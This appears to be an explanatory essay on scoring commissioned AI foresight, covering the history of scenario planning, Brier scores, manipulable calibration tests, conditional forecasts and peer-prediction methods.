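# Can private commissioned foresight about AI be held to an accuracy standard?

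## What private commissioned foresight is, and the standards it could be held to

Commissioned foresight consists of scenarios, forecasts and risk assessments made for a client who pays for or mandates them. It is private when only the client or a regulator bound to confidentiality sees it. Governments and companies have bought such work since the 1950s, most famously on nuclear war and the price of oil. They now buy it on artificial intelligence, and in most cases nobody later compares it with what happened.

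The AI developer OpenAI, for example, commissioned a small forecasting project before it launched its GPT-4 model in 2023, because it worried that the release would speed up a race among developers and erode safety standards. It chose forecasters for their numerical records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would change concrete signs of such a race. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, reports in one sentence that waiting six more months would reduce the acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. The card includes no questions, probabilities or dates, so outsiders can't check the forecasters' work. Even OpenAI can't check the forecasts about a six-month delay, because it launched without one. The forecasts about the actual launch could still be scored today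 if OpenAI kept the numbers.

The products that clients buy differ in how far they commit their maker to a specific claim. A scenario describes a possible future, usually as one of a set and usually without a probability. A forecast is a statement about a future event with a date and a probability, or a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, in numbers or in words such as "low". Readers can interpret such words differently. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion "a fair chance". General David Gray later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favourable odds. A record of outcomes cannot show whether a forecaster who writes "a fair chance" is accurate, because nobody knows which probability to test.

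### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Scenario planning began as a response to failed attempts to calculate nuclear strategy. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had set up, tried to do this with the statistical methods that had served the Allies in battle. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes one model whose solution was a fleet of ageing bombers carrying no bombs, meant only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, grew frustrated with this approach and wrote imagined futures instead, as "ersatz experience" of a war that nobody had fought. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Chessboard Interrobang / Burden of Dreams* (2022), the screenwriter Leo Rosten, who worked with RAND, suggested calling them "scenarios", a slightly outmoded term for film outlines, because it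 made the projections sound less intimidating.

The American practice came to attach degrees of likelihood to its futures, while a parallel French school asked what ought to happen. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell did neither. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, describes how Ted Newland and Pierre Wack insisted that a scenario should first of all be plausible. Shell already had a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and, according to the book, got a lot wrong. Meanwhile, internal studies looking ahead to the year 2000 had pointed to a coming sellers' market in oil.

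In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the B family, oil stayed plentiful, and the team wrote those scenarios to show how much luck that would take. The embargo came in autumn 1973, and Shell's method became the model for the field. A US government report from the early 2000s estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

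The buyers of foresight about AI are mostly governments and AI developers. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for AI in 2030, which it published in 2025. Its 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, records wide use of the first set across government. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day exercise in spring 2025 with the think tank CIGI, which then published *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND also still does this kind of work. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants who included senior government officials, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field. Smaller suppliers provide probabilities. For example, *Bridging the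 gap on AI safety policy* describes how the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting produced forecasts on five AI scenarios for a competition in writing advice to officials. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds to the demand by having developers estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk.

We know about these cases because someone chose to publish them. HuffPost's *Reframing the Future*, a review of Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson's book on scenario practice, describes much of the field as confidential analysis for purposes ranging from private investment to national defence. The published cases are therefore probably not representative of the private ones.

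Some commissioned work is public from the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came from a mandate that governments gave at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the national nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on a consolidated draft. The 2026 edition also draws on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Anyone who doubts a claim can follow the references or return to the text in 2030, whereas a private client has only its own staff to check the work it commissions.

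A published text can still be untestable. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, and no outcome could contradict that.

### Why the work stays private

The most obvious reason to keep foresight private is commercial advantage. Shell has released public versions of its global scenarios only since 1992. These are smaller than the internal versions and come out after the company has had time to profit from the originals. Wilkinson and Kupers note that scenario work on greater China, which one of Shell's planners started in the 1980s, remains unpublished. In security work, the concern is that an exercise that identifies gaps in, for example, a country's pandemic defences would also show enemies where those gaps are.

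Candour seems to be the reason for privacy that practitioners care about most. A scenario is a story that nobody has to defend, so managers can discuss an unwelcome future without contradicting their chief executive. Doug McKay, who helped the Chinese government build scenarios while at Shell, recalled that getting officials to think outside the official plan "was like pulling teeth". It took a year, and it taught the Shell team things about official thinking that they would not have learned in any business negotiation. Few of those officials would have spoken as freely if their words were going to be published.

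These are stronger reasons against publishing forecasts than against scoring them. A company can privately compare last year's forecasts with last year's events without revealing anything to its rivals. Candour is harder to protect, because people who know their forecasts are being scored may make safer or vaguer statements even if the scores stay inside the company.

### Outcome, process and usefulness

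A client who wanted to hold such work to a standard could mean several things by it.

An outcome standard judges foresight by whether its claims about the future turned out to be correct, which is what most people mean by accuracy. The client has to wait for the outcome, and the claims have to be specific enough to be proved wrong.

A process standard judges foresight by how its makers produced it: their methods, evidence, independence and records. It is practical because a client can apply it on the day of delivery, but it also encourages superficial compliance. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Wade and co-authors of the climate scenarios that 24 major Australian companies reported. Wade's team looked at qualities such as plausibility, coherence, transparency and internal consistency,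 all of which a company's scenarios could have while being badly wrong about the climate. Most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios or what they had assumed, and many treated the exercise as box-ticking.

A usefulness standard measures whether the work improved the client's decisions. Scenarios fairly clearly influenced decisions at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, where about 25 executives drafted scenarios for 2040 in a three-day workshop in early 2016. According to Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, management then rejected investment proposals that did not take all three resulting scenarios into account. It is much harder to say whether the scenarios improved the company's decisions, because nobody can see the investments it would otherwise have made. Evidence on whether scenario planning improves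 decisions in general is thin, and the few experiments conflict, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* acknowledges.

Wack had two tests for scenarios, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of him. The first is a usefulness standard: scenarios must lead to action, since otherwise they are only "interesting speculation". The second is that managers must not be able to look back and see that the set missed something important. This is partly an outcome standard, because a planner who accepts it agrees to have the scenarios judged against later events, but it tests their coverage and not the probabilities attached to them.

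### Are scenarios predictions?

Many scenario planners think it is a mistake to score their work for accuracy, because scenarios are meant to prepare people for events that may never happen. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, based the case on the failures of forecasting. He argued that forecasts are right more often than not, and that this "is what makes them so dangerous." In his view, they assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack wanted managers to accept uncertainty and reason with it, because he did not think better forecasters would solve the problem.

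Wack's 1972 scenarios interested Shell's managers, but no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that scenarios had to change the managers' picture of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that a scenario which left it unchanged was "water on a stone". When the oil shock came and colleagues congratulated the team on getting it right, a member replied, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers.'" The Oxford school around Ramírez takes the same view today. Ramírez and colleagues refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios because, they argue, turbulent conditions make precise ones impossible. They ask that scenarios be plausible, challenging and useful.

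Probabilities over a set of scenarios have to add up to 100%, which requires a complete list of futures that exclude one another. Shell's planners thought that no such list exists over long horizons. The scenarios in a good set are also meant to contradict one another. In 2020 RAND described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. At most one can come true, so a judge who marked each scenario against events would fail at least three, however good the work was.

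J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, answer that readers judge how likely a scenario is even when its writers give no probabilities. A vivid, detailed story feels likelier than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more probable than a war with China from any cause. A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, comes true as told about 11% of the time. Shell also saw readers infer probabilities. When its planners offered three scenarios in the mid-1970s, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

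Their remedy is to keep each scenario intact and attach a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is arriving. For "Triumphant China" they proposed, among others, whether China would control the island of Itu Aba on 31 December 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, have since turned this into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Analysts break a scenario into drivers, the drivers into observable signals and the signals into questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most valuable to the client, and update the scenario as the forecasts change.

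The method's inventors concede that it has limits. Tetlock, Scoblic and their colleague Barbara Mellers write that the specificity a resolvable question needs "precludes asking 'big' questions", a line quoted in *Future Indices* by CSET, a technology policy centre that built a forecasting project on the same idea. Scoblic and Tetlock also accept that even the best forecasters come to look like random guessers three to five years out, and much scenario work extends further than that.

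The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* supports using probabilities in some scenario projects but not in others, and Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, want a wider choice of methods than just those two. Derbyshire, Önkal and Aven (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, raise a harder problem for the planners, which is that asking for plausibility does not stretch participants' thinking if they take "plausible" to mean "probable".

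Wack's own account may be the best evidence that scenarios contain predictions. His team considered the A family the most likely outcome. It called one B scenario "three miracles", partly because the scenario required every oil province to yield large enough reserves at the same time, and Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30% chance of doing so. With three independent provinces, the combined chance would be under 3%. By 1973 the team regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as certain, but left open its timing, its size and how governments and companies would react. Wack says the planners had first wanted scenarios they "would not be ashamed of" when they later compared them with reality, and changed that goal once they saw how little the managers had acted.

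So it is a category mistake to score a whole story as a prediction, but not to score the claims inside it about what is certain, what is impossible and which outcomes are more likely than others. Those claims were either right or wrong, and at Shell they accounted for much of the stories' persuasiveness.

### How to score a probability

Scoring a forecast starts with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast event happened. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran four forecasting tournaments on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, written by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, reports that the team studied over a million forecasts on more than 500 such events. The tournaments measured success with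 the Brier score.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose a ministry has bought five forecasts and all five dates have passed:

| Forecast | Probability given | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
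| B | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| D | 30% | no | 0.09 |
| E | 10% | no | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.64, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.128. Someone who answers 50% to everything is off by 0.5 every time, and so always scores 0.25. The ministry's supplier did better than that. But if event A had failed to happen, its gap would have been 0.81 and the supplier's score 0.288, worse than the person who knows nothing. One surprise reverses the verdict, and no client should choose a supplier on five questions. (Some published work also adds the gap for the "no" side, which doubles every figure and puts the constant 50% at 0.5.)

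Two different skills go into the score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In the table two events out of five happened. A forecaster who had said 40% each time would have been perfectly calibrated and of no help in telling the events apart, with a score of 0.24. Another who had said 55% for A and B and 45% for the rest would have separated them perfectly, but far too timidly, and scored about 0.20. The parts fit together exactly:

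Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that happened, and the last term measures how hard the questions were for someone who knew only that share. If events of some kind happen 10% of the time, a person who always answers 10% scores 0.09 in the long run. A supplier who scores 0.12 on such questions looks excellent compared with someone who always answers 50%, but does worse than the person who always answers 10%. The client can't learn much from the score without a baseline forecast, such as a past frequency or a trend line, to compare it with.

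The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². That expression is smallest when p equals q, so reporting any other number worsens the expected score. This gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe if they care about the score, but those who care about pleasing the client have other incentives.

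### From a scenario sentence to a question

The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI progress could "accelerate dramatically" by 2030. A clairvoyant would have to ask what that means. The report also provides a usable measure: AI agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is a little over threefold growth in a year. Two years of growth at that rate would be about ninefold, so "accelerate dramatically" could defensibly mean ninefold growth in a single year. The forecasting question could then be: will the length of software task that the best publicly available AI agent completes at least 80% of the time grow at least ninefold between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027?

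The resolution criteria have to specify which organisation's measurements count, the deadline for publishing them, and what happens if the organisation stops measuring or changes its set of tasks. They also need a rule for when agents complete nearly every task in the set, because the measure then stops rising even though the agents may still be improving.

Growth of less than 1.5-fold could count as the plateau, and growth between 1.5-fold and ninefold as the current pace. A supplier who puts 20%, 65% and 15% on plateau, current pace and acceleration gives information that the original sentence did not. If progress does accelerate, the squared gap between the 15% forecast and the outcome is 0.72. The report's suggestion that AI systems might cause the acceleration by speeding up AI research needs a separate question, which measures how much of the research they do. The scenario's writers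 may object that they did not mean ninefold. They should do so before the client fixes the wording, because if the wording can be disputed afterwards, a supplier can explain away any miss.

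## What a test of forecasters can prove in theory

Once a client and a supplier have agreed on the wording of their questions, the client needs a scoring rule that gives the supplier no reason to misstate its probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simple rule that fails to do this, in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance does better by exaggerating, because she expects to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if she says 80%, but 0.8 if she says 100%.

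A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and rearranging the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p shows why:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the squared term depends on what she reports, so saying 60% while believing 80% makes her expected score worse by 0.04. If q is the true probability instead of her belief, the same formula gives the average amount by which being wrong worsens her score.

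This works only if the forecaster wants the best average score. If a client renews only the top scorer's contract, every supplier has a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities, because second place earns nothing. The client doesn't have to score every forecast, though. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the incentive to forecast honestly remains as long as each forecast has some chance of being scored.

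There are many proper scoring rules, and every decision generates one, which scores a forecast by the loss the client suffers from acting on it. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is also calibrated by every other bounded proper rule, but that the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can depend on the rule. So before seeing any forecasts, the client should choose a rule that fits its decision.

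### How to pass a test while knowing nothing

Calibration is the most popular test of a forecaster, but it is weak because someone who always forecasts the overall frequency will pass it. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated.

That forecaster had to know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even this knowledge is unnecessary, because there is a forecasting method that ends up calibrated on any sequence of events.

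An easier test only compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how a forecaster can cheat it without knowing anything about weather. She keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes, and says 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. After each day, the total is either plus or minus a half. After 100 days, her average forecast is therefore half a percentage point away from the frequency of rain, even though nearly all her forecasts were absurd.

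A full calibration test is harder to pass because it groups the days by forecast and checks each group. The cheat now has to randomise. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry whenever she said more. The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses this opponent to prove that randomising is enough. If he had to announce his method first, including how he would randomise, the cheat could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest percentage point, and be almost perfectly calibrated over a long run. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, implies that the order of moves doesn't matter if both can randomise. So she must also have a randomised method that works when she moves first, against any weather.

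Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the same problem affects any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and passes someone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. If the opponent announces his method first, the forecaster can report the true probabilities and pass. Swapping the order of moves again gives a method by which someone who knows nothing passes 95% of the time, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests that can wait indefinitely before rejecting anyone. Shmaya extended it to every "Borel" test of forecasts against outcomes, which includes practically any test a statistician would write down.

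The proofs assume three things:

- The tester knows nothing about how the events come about, so the test has to pass a true expert whatever the truth is.
- The test uses only the forecasts that the expert made along the way and the events that followed.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will pick one test over another.

These results also show only that a cheating method exists, not that anyone could carry it out. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible. Testing can still be useful, but merely passing a test the supplier knew about is poor evidence that the supplier knows anything.

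A good Brier score doesn't settle the matter either, because the best attainable score depends on the true probabilities, which the client doesn't know. A score of 0.2 is poor on questions an expert could answer with certainty, but it is the best anyone could expect on questions whose true chances are all about 72% or 28%. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

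Even a real expert can pass a calibration test and mislead the client. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that the expert can average her true forecasts together and still pass, but can't make them more extreme. Suppose the risk of a failure is 10% in half of all quarters and 70% in the other half, and the client buys extra protection whenever the forecast is at least 40%. A supplier who also sells the protection can forecast 40% every quarter. The failure happens 40% of the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the client buys protection twice as often as it would if it knew each quarter's true risk.

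### Ways round the theorems

A client can ask for a complete theory at the outset instead of just one forecast per period. Such a theory includes what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), also by Olszewski and Sandroni, constructs a test that requires a theory of this kind and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Such tests are of little practical use so far, since an ignorant forecaster may survive for an extremely long time before failing. But scenario planners have a small advantage here, because a set of scenarios that spells out what would follow from each turn of events is closer to a complete theory than a list of quarterly forecasts is.

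Another approach is to rule out some theories in advance. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated draws from one urn. Under that assumption, there is a test that an informed expert is likely to pass and that no uninformed one can be sure of passing. The drawback is that the client rejects a true expert whose theory lies outside the permitted class. This drawback seems serious for AI, because hardly anyone who forecasts AI thinks that outcomes from 2023 and 2026 are interchangeable.

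For a long time, it seemed that contracts could not screen out uninformed experts. Olszewski and Sandroni considered a contract that pays the expert at once and punishes her if a test later rejects her theory. If every informed expert would accept it, so would an uninformed one, even one who judges the offer by its worst case. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023; revised December 2026) offers a partial solution by redefining an expert as someone who knows how to look for the answer but doesn't have it at the start.

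In Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, the adviser gets a fee, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Their example has two possible outcomes, and a pilot study cuts an undecided person's chance of naming the wrong one from 1/2 to 3/8. Say the penalty is 80, the study costs 5 and the fee is 37. An undecided expert runs the study, expects to pay 30 in penalties plus 5 for the study, and comes out 2 ahead. An undecided charlatan can't run the study, expects to pay 40, and declines. But a charlatan who is 60% sure of one outcome expects to pay only 32, and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if any expert would accept a contract, some charlatans would accept it too, so a contract can screen out only charlatans who are unsure enough.

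In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Pęski define a mathematical standard of usefulness. They judge advice by its value to the decision-maker rather than by whether the expert is informed.

The most practical solution is to hire several forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart's test, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. If one says 80% and another says 30% on the same twenty questions, they can't both match how often the events happen. A true expert always passes the test, and false experts fail it except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. The guarantee weakens if none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, which may well be the normal situation in forecasting AI. A test can still be made hard for all of them to cheat at once, but it will then fail some true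 experts too.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) favours the likelihood ratio, a test that doesn't require grouping questions. For each question, the client divides the probability the first supplier gave to the actual outcome by the probability the second gave it, then multiplies the results across all questions. A final ratio of 20 means that the full set of outcomes was 20 times more likely under the first supplier's forecasts than under the second's.

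### Why a record can't validate a catastrophe estimate

The likelihood ratio also shows how long such a comparison takes. Experts have put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reach certain skills. Suppose one supplier forecasts 0.3% and another 1.5%, one of them is right, and the client wants a likelihood ratio of 20 before it believes either.

A year with a catastrophe multiplies the ratio in favour of the higher figure by 0.015/0.003 = 5. A year without one multiplies it by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: a catastrophe adds 1.6094, a quiet year subtracts 0.012109, and the client needs a total of ln 20 = 2.996. If the true risk is 1.5%, the evidence for it grows each year by an average of

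0.015 × 1.6094 − 0.985 × 0.012109 = 0.01221, and 2.996 / 0.01221 ≈ 245 years.

If the true risk is 0.3%, the evidence for the lower figure grows by an average of

0.997 × 0.012109 − 0.003 × 1.6094 = 0.00724, and 2.996 / 0.00724 ≈ 410 years.

The test takes longer when the lower figure is right because one unlucky catastrophe cancels the evidence from about 133 quiet years. The years must also be independent, with constant risk, and nobody will see 245 such years with AI. Counting fifty companies over five years as 250 company-years doesn't help much if the companies use similar models with the same flaws.

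A decade without a catastrophe favours a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.13. The Brier score is no more sensitive. If one supplier's estimate is right, the other's expected score is worse by only (0.015 − 0.003)² = 0.000144. So any claim that events have validated an estimate this small is false, even if the estimate is good. The same record would count heavily against much larger estimates, such as 30% a year, because at that risk ten years without a catastrophe would have less than a 3% chance.

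This tempts advisers to report small risks as zero. An adviser who says 0% every year about a risk that is really 1.5% has an 86% chance of a perfect record after ten years. Foster and Vohra describe money managers who similarly use derivatives to look good for long periods, by hiding large losses in rare events. A penalty due after the event may not deter anyone. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an adviser whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy at the end of the quarter. The adviser will collect only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a 0% chance of bankruptcy.

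Forecasters often turn to precursors, such as near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose one near miss in fifty becomes a catastrophe. Yearly catastrophe risks of 0.3% and 1.5% then correspond to 0.15 and 0.75 near misses a year. If near misses arrive independently at a steady rate, the ratio in the same calculation reaches 20 after an average of about five years if the higher rate is true and about eight if the lower is, and a client can wait that long.

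But those years of counting test only the rate of near misses. If one near miss in ten becomes a catastrophe, rather than one in fifty, then 0.15 near misses a year means an annual risk of 1.5%, which the client thought it had ruled out. The share of near misses that become catastrophes needs its own support, from a well-understood mechanism or from past cases in which near misses turned into disasters. Engineers often have both for machines that have been failing for decades. For existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, complain of "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Proxies seem elusive for most AI catastrophes too, since nobody has watched one develop from its precursors.

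### Thirty-two clients and a perfect record

Even when events are frequent, a client who sees only part of a forecaster's record can be misled by it. In an old swindle, a market tipster writes to 32 clients. He tells 16 of them that a share will rise this week and the other 16 that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 16 who got the correct prediction, and splits them again. After five rounds, one client has seen five correct predictions in a row.

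That client's arithmetic is correct. Someone who always knows the outcome is 32 times as likely to make five correct calls as someone who tosses a coin, so the evidence exceeds the threshold of 20. The client reaches the wrong conclusion only because it can't see the other 31 sets of letters.

Confidentiality makes it easy to send clients conflicting forecasts, because they can't compare their letters. A misleading record can also arise without fraud. If 32 honest suppliers guess at random on five even-odds questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets them all right, and a supplier that does can advertise its perfect score. A developer could likewise commission several confidential risk assessments and show a regulator the mildest. The remedy is a complete list of forecasts, fixed before the events, for instance by sealing them, so that the misses are counted too.

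### Forecasts that change what they predict

A client often has power over the event it is asking about, so a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a developer asks how likely it is that criminals will use its new model in a major attack. The true risk is 40% without extra safeguards and 5% with them, and the developer will add the safeguards if the forecast is 30% or more. No single number can be right, because any forecast of 30% or more leads the developer to cut the risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 40%.

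Her expected Brier score is 0.36 if she says 5%, 0.17 if she says 40%, and 0.11 if she says 30%. Since lower scores are better, she does best by naming the lowest number that triggers the safeguards, which is not the true risk in either case. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that q doesn't change with her choice of p, but here it does. A naive audit would do more harm, because it would probably find no attack, mark the 40% down as alarmist and encourage the next forecaster to give a lower number.

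The natural fix is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the risk if the developer adds the safeguards and one of the risk if it doesn't. Both forecasts can then be honest and correct, but the client can score only the one for the choice it makes. A developer that adds the safeguards may eventually learn whether the 5% forecast was about right. It will never learn whether the risk without them was really 40%, which was the reason for adding them. OpenAI's forecasts about delaying GPT-4 couldn't be scored for the same reason.

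A forecaster who knows this can also exploit it. If she is unsure about one option and confident about the other, she can improve her expected score by making the uncertain option sound terrible, so that the client never tries it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that markets built to guide decisions must give every option some chance of being chosen at random. A company might accept a random choice of wording for a warning label, but it is unlikely to accept one when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

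Paired forecasts can mislead even when both are accurate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so even a forecaster convinced that masks save lives could correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. They propose asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else held equal. The client cares about that question, but no outcome can ever answer it.

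### Scoring forecasters against one another

For questions like that, and for those that won't resolve for decades, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer well, each forecaster's best guess at that group's median is their best guess at the truth.

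If they expect something else, the method fails. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century, who get a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all run a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. No one gains by deviating alone in any of these cases. The proposed safeguard is to include at least one person whom everybody knows to be diligent, because the others then have to match her forecast to win.

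The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In June 2021 the team asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of that month. Some expected a Brier score, some expected a score for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and some knew that nobody would score them. The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so that lower is better:

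| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Brier score | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

On a second measure, which used the participants' whole range of estimates, not just the middle one, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score, but both did better than no scoring. So people seem to try harder when they expect to be compared with good forecasters.

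Lehmann points out, however, that the participants were predicting superforecasters who were themselves competing to match real outcomes, so the participants may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups forecasting 2050 have no such link to real outcomes. The researchers' second study, in which two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 sets of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, is closer to real use. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking holds up in hindsight, but the scoring rewarded the teams for agreeing, which they largely did.

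Many related methods exist. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score each person against a combination of other people's estimates, and found this competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market in which people forecast one after another until it closes at a random moment. The last forecast serves as the answer because the last person has seen the most information. This works in theory if the participants are rational and start from the same prior beliefs. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as bets, but reports that the guarantees of peer scoring don't fully apply when the same people both trade and check the evidence.

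Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and doesn't yet recommend them for policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Some can also make reports less truthful. He describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players whose pay depended on matching one another's reports soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while players paid a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment probably overstates the danger, because the game made collusion unusually easy and honest reporting effortless.

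All of these methods share a weakness: to some degree, they reward agreement. If every forecaster has read the same three reports and absorbed the same mistake, they will all score well, and someone who knows better has a reason to keep quiet. Lehmann's example is a person labelling a photograph who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because that is what the others will type. Karger and colleagues answer that in large teams a useful fact rarely stays private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That may be true of an article in an obscure language, but no one outside a developer can find its unpublished test results, and clients often pay private forecasters to use information of that kind.

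## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers think. A researcher can test whether scenarios do this without waiting decades, by giving them to some people and not others, asking everyone for a forecast or a decision, and comparing the answers. If she invents the task, she also knows the right answer, which a client almost never does.

Few researchers have tested whether scenarios improve judgement. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 methods for building scenarios and note that few have been tested. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched for experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students as subjects.

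### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

People tend to be too confident in their forecasts. When asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing next year's sales, they usually give one so narrow that the true figure falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. Consultants sell scenarios partly as a cure for this, because a manager who has just imagined several futures should give a wider range.

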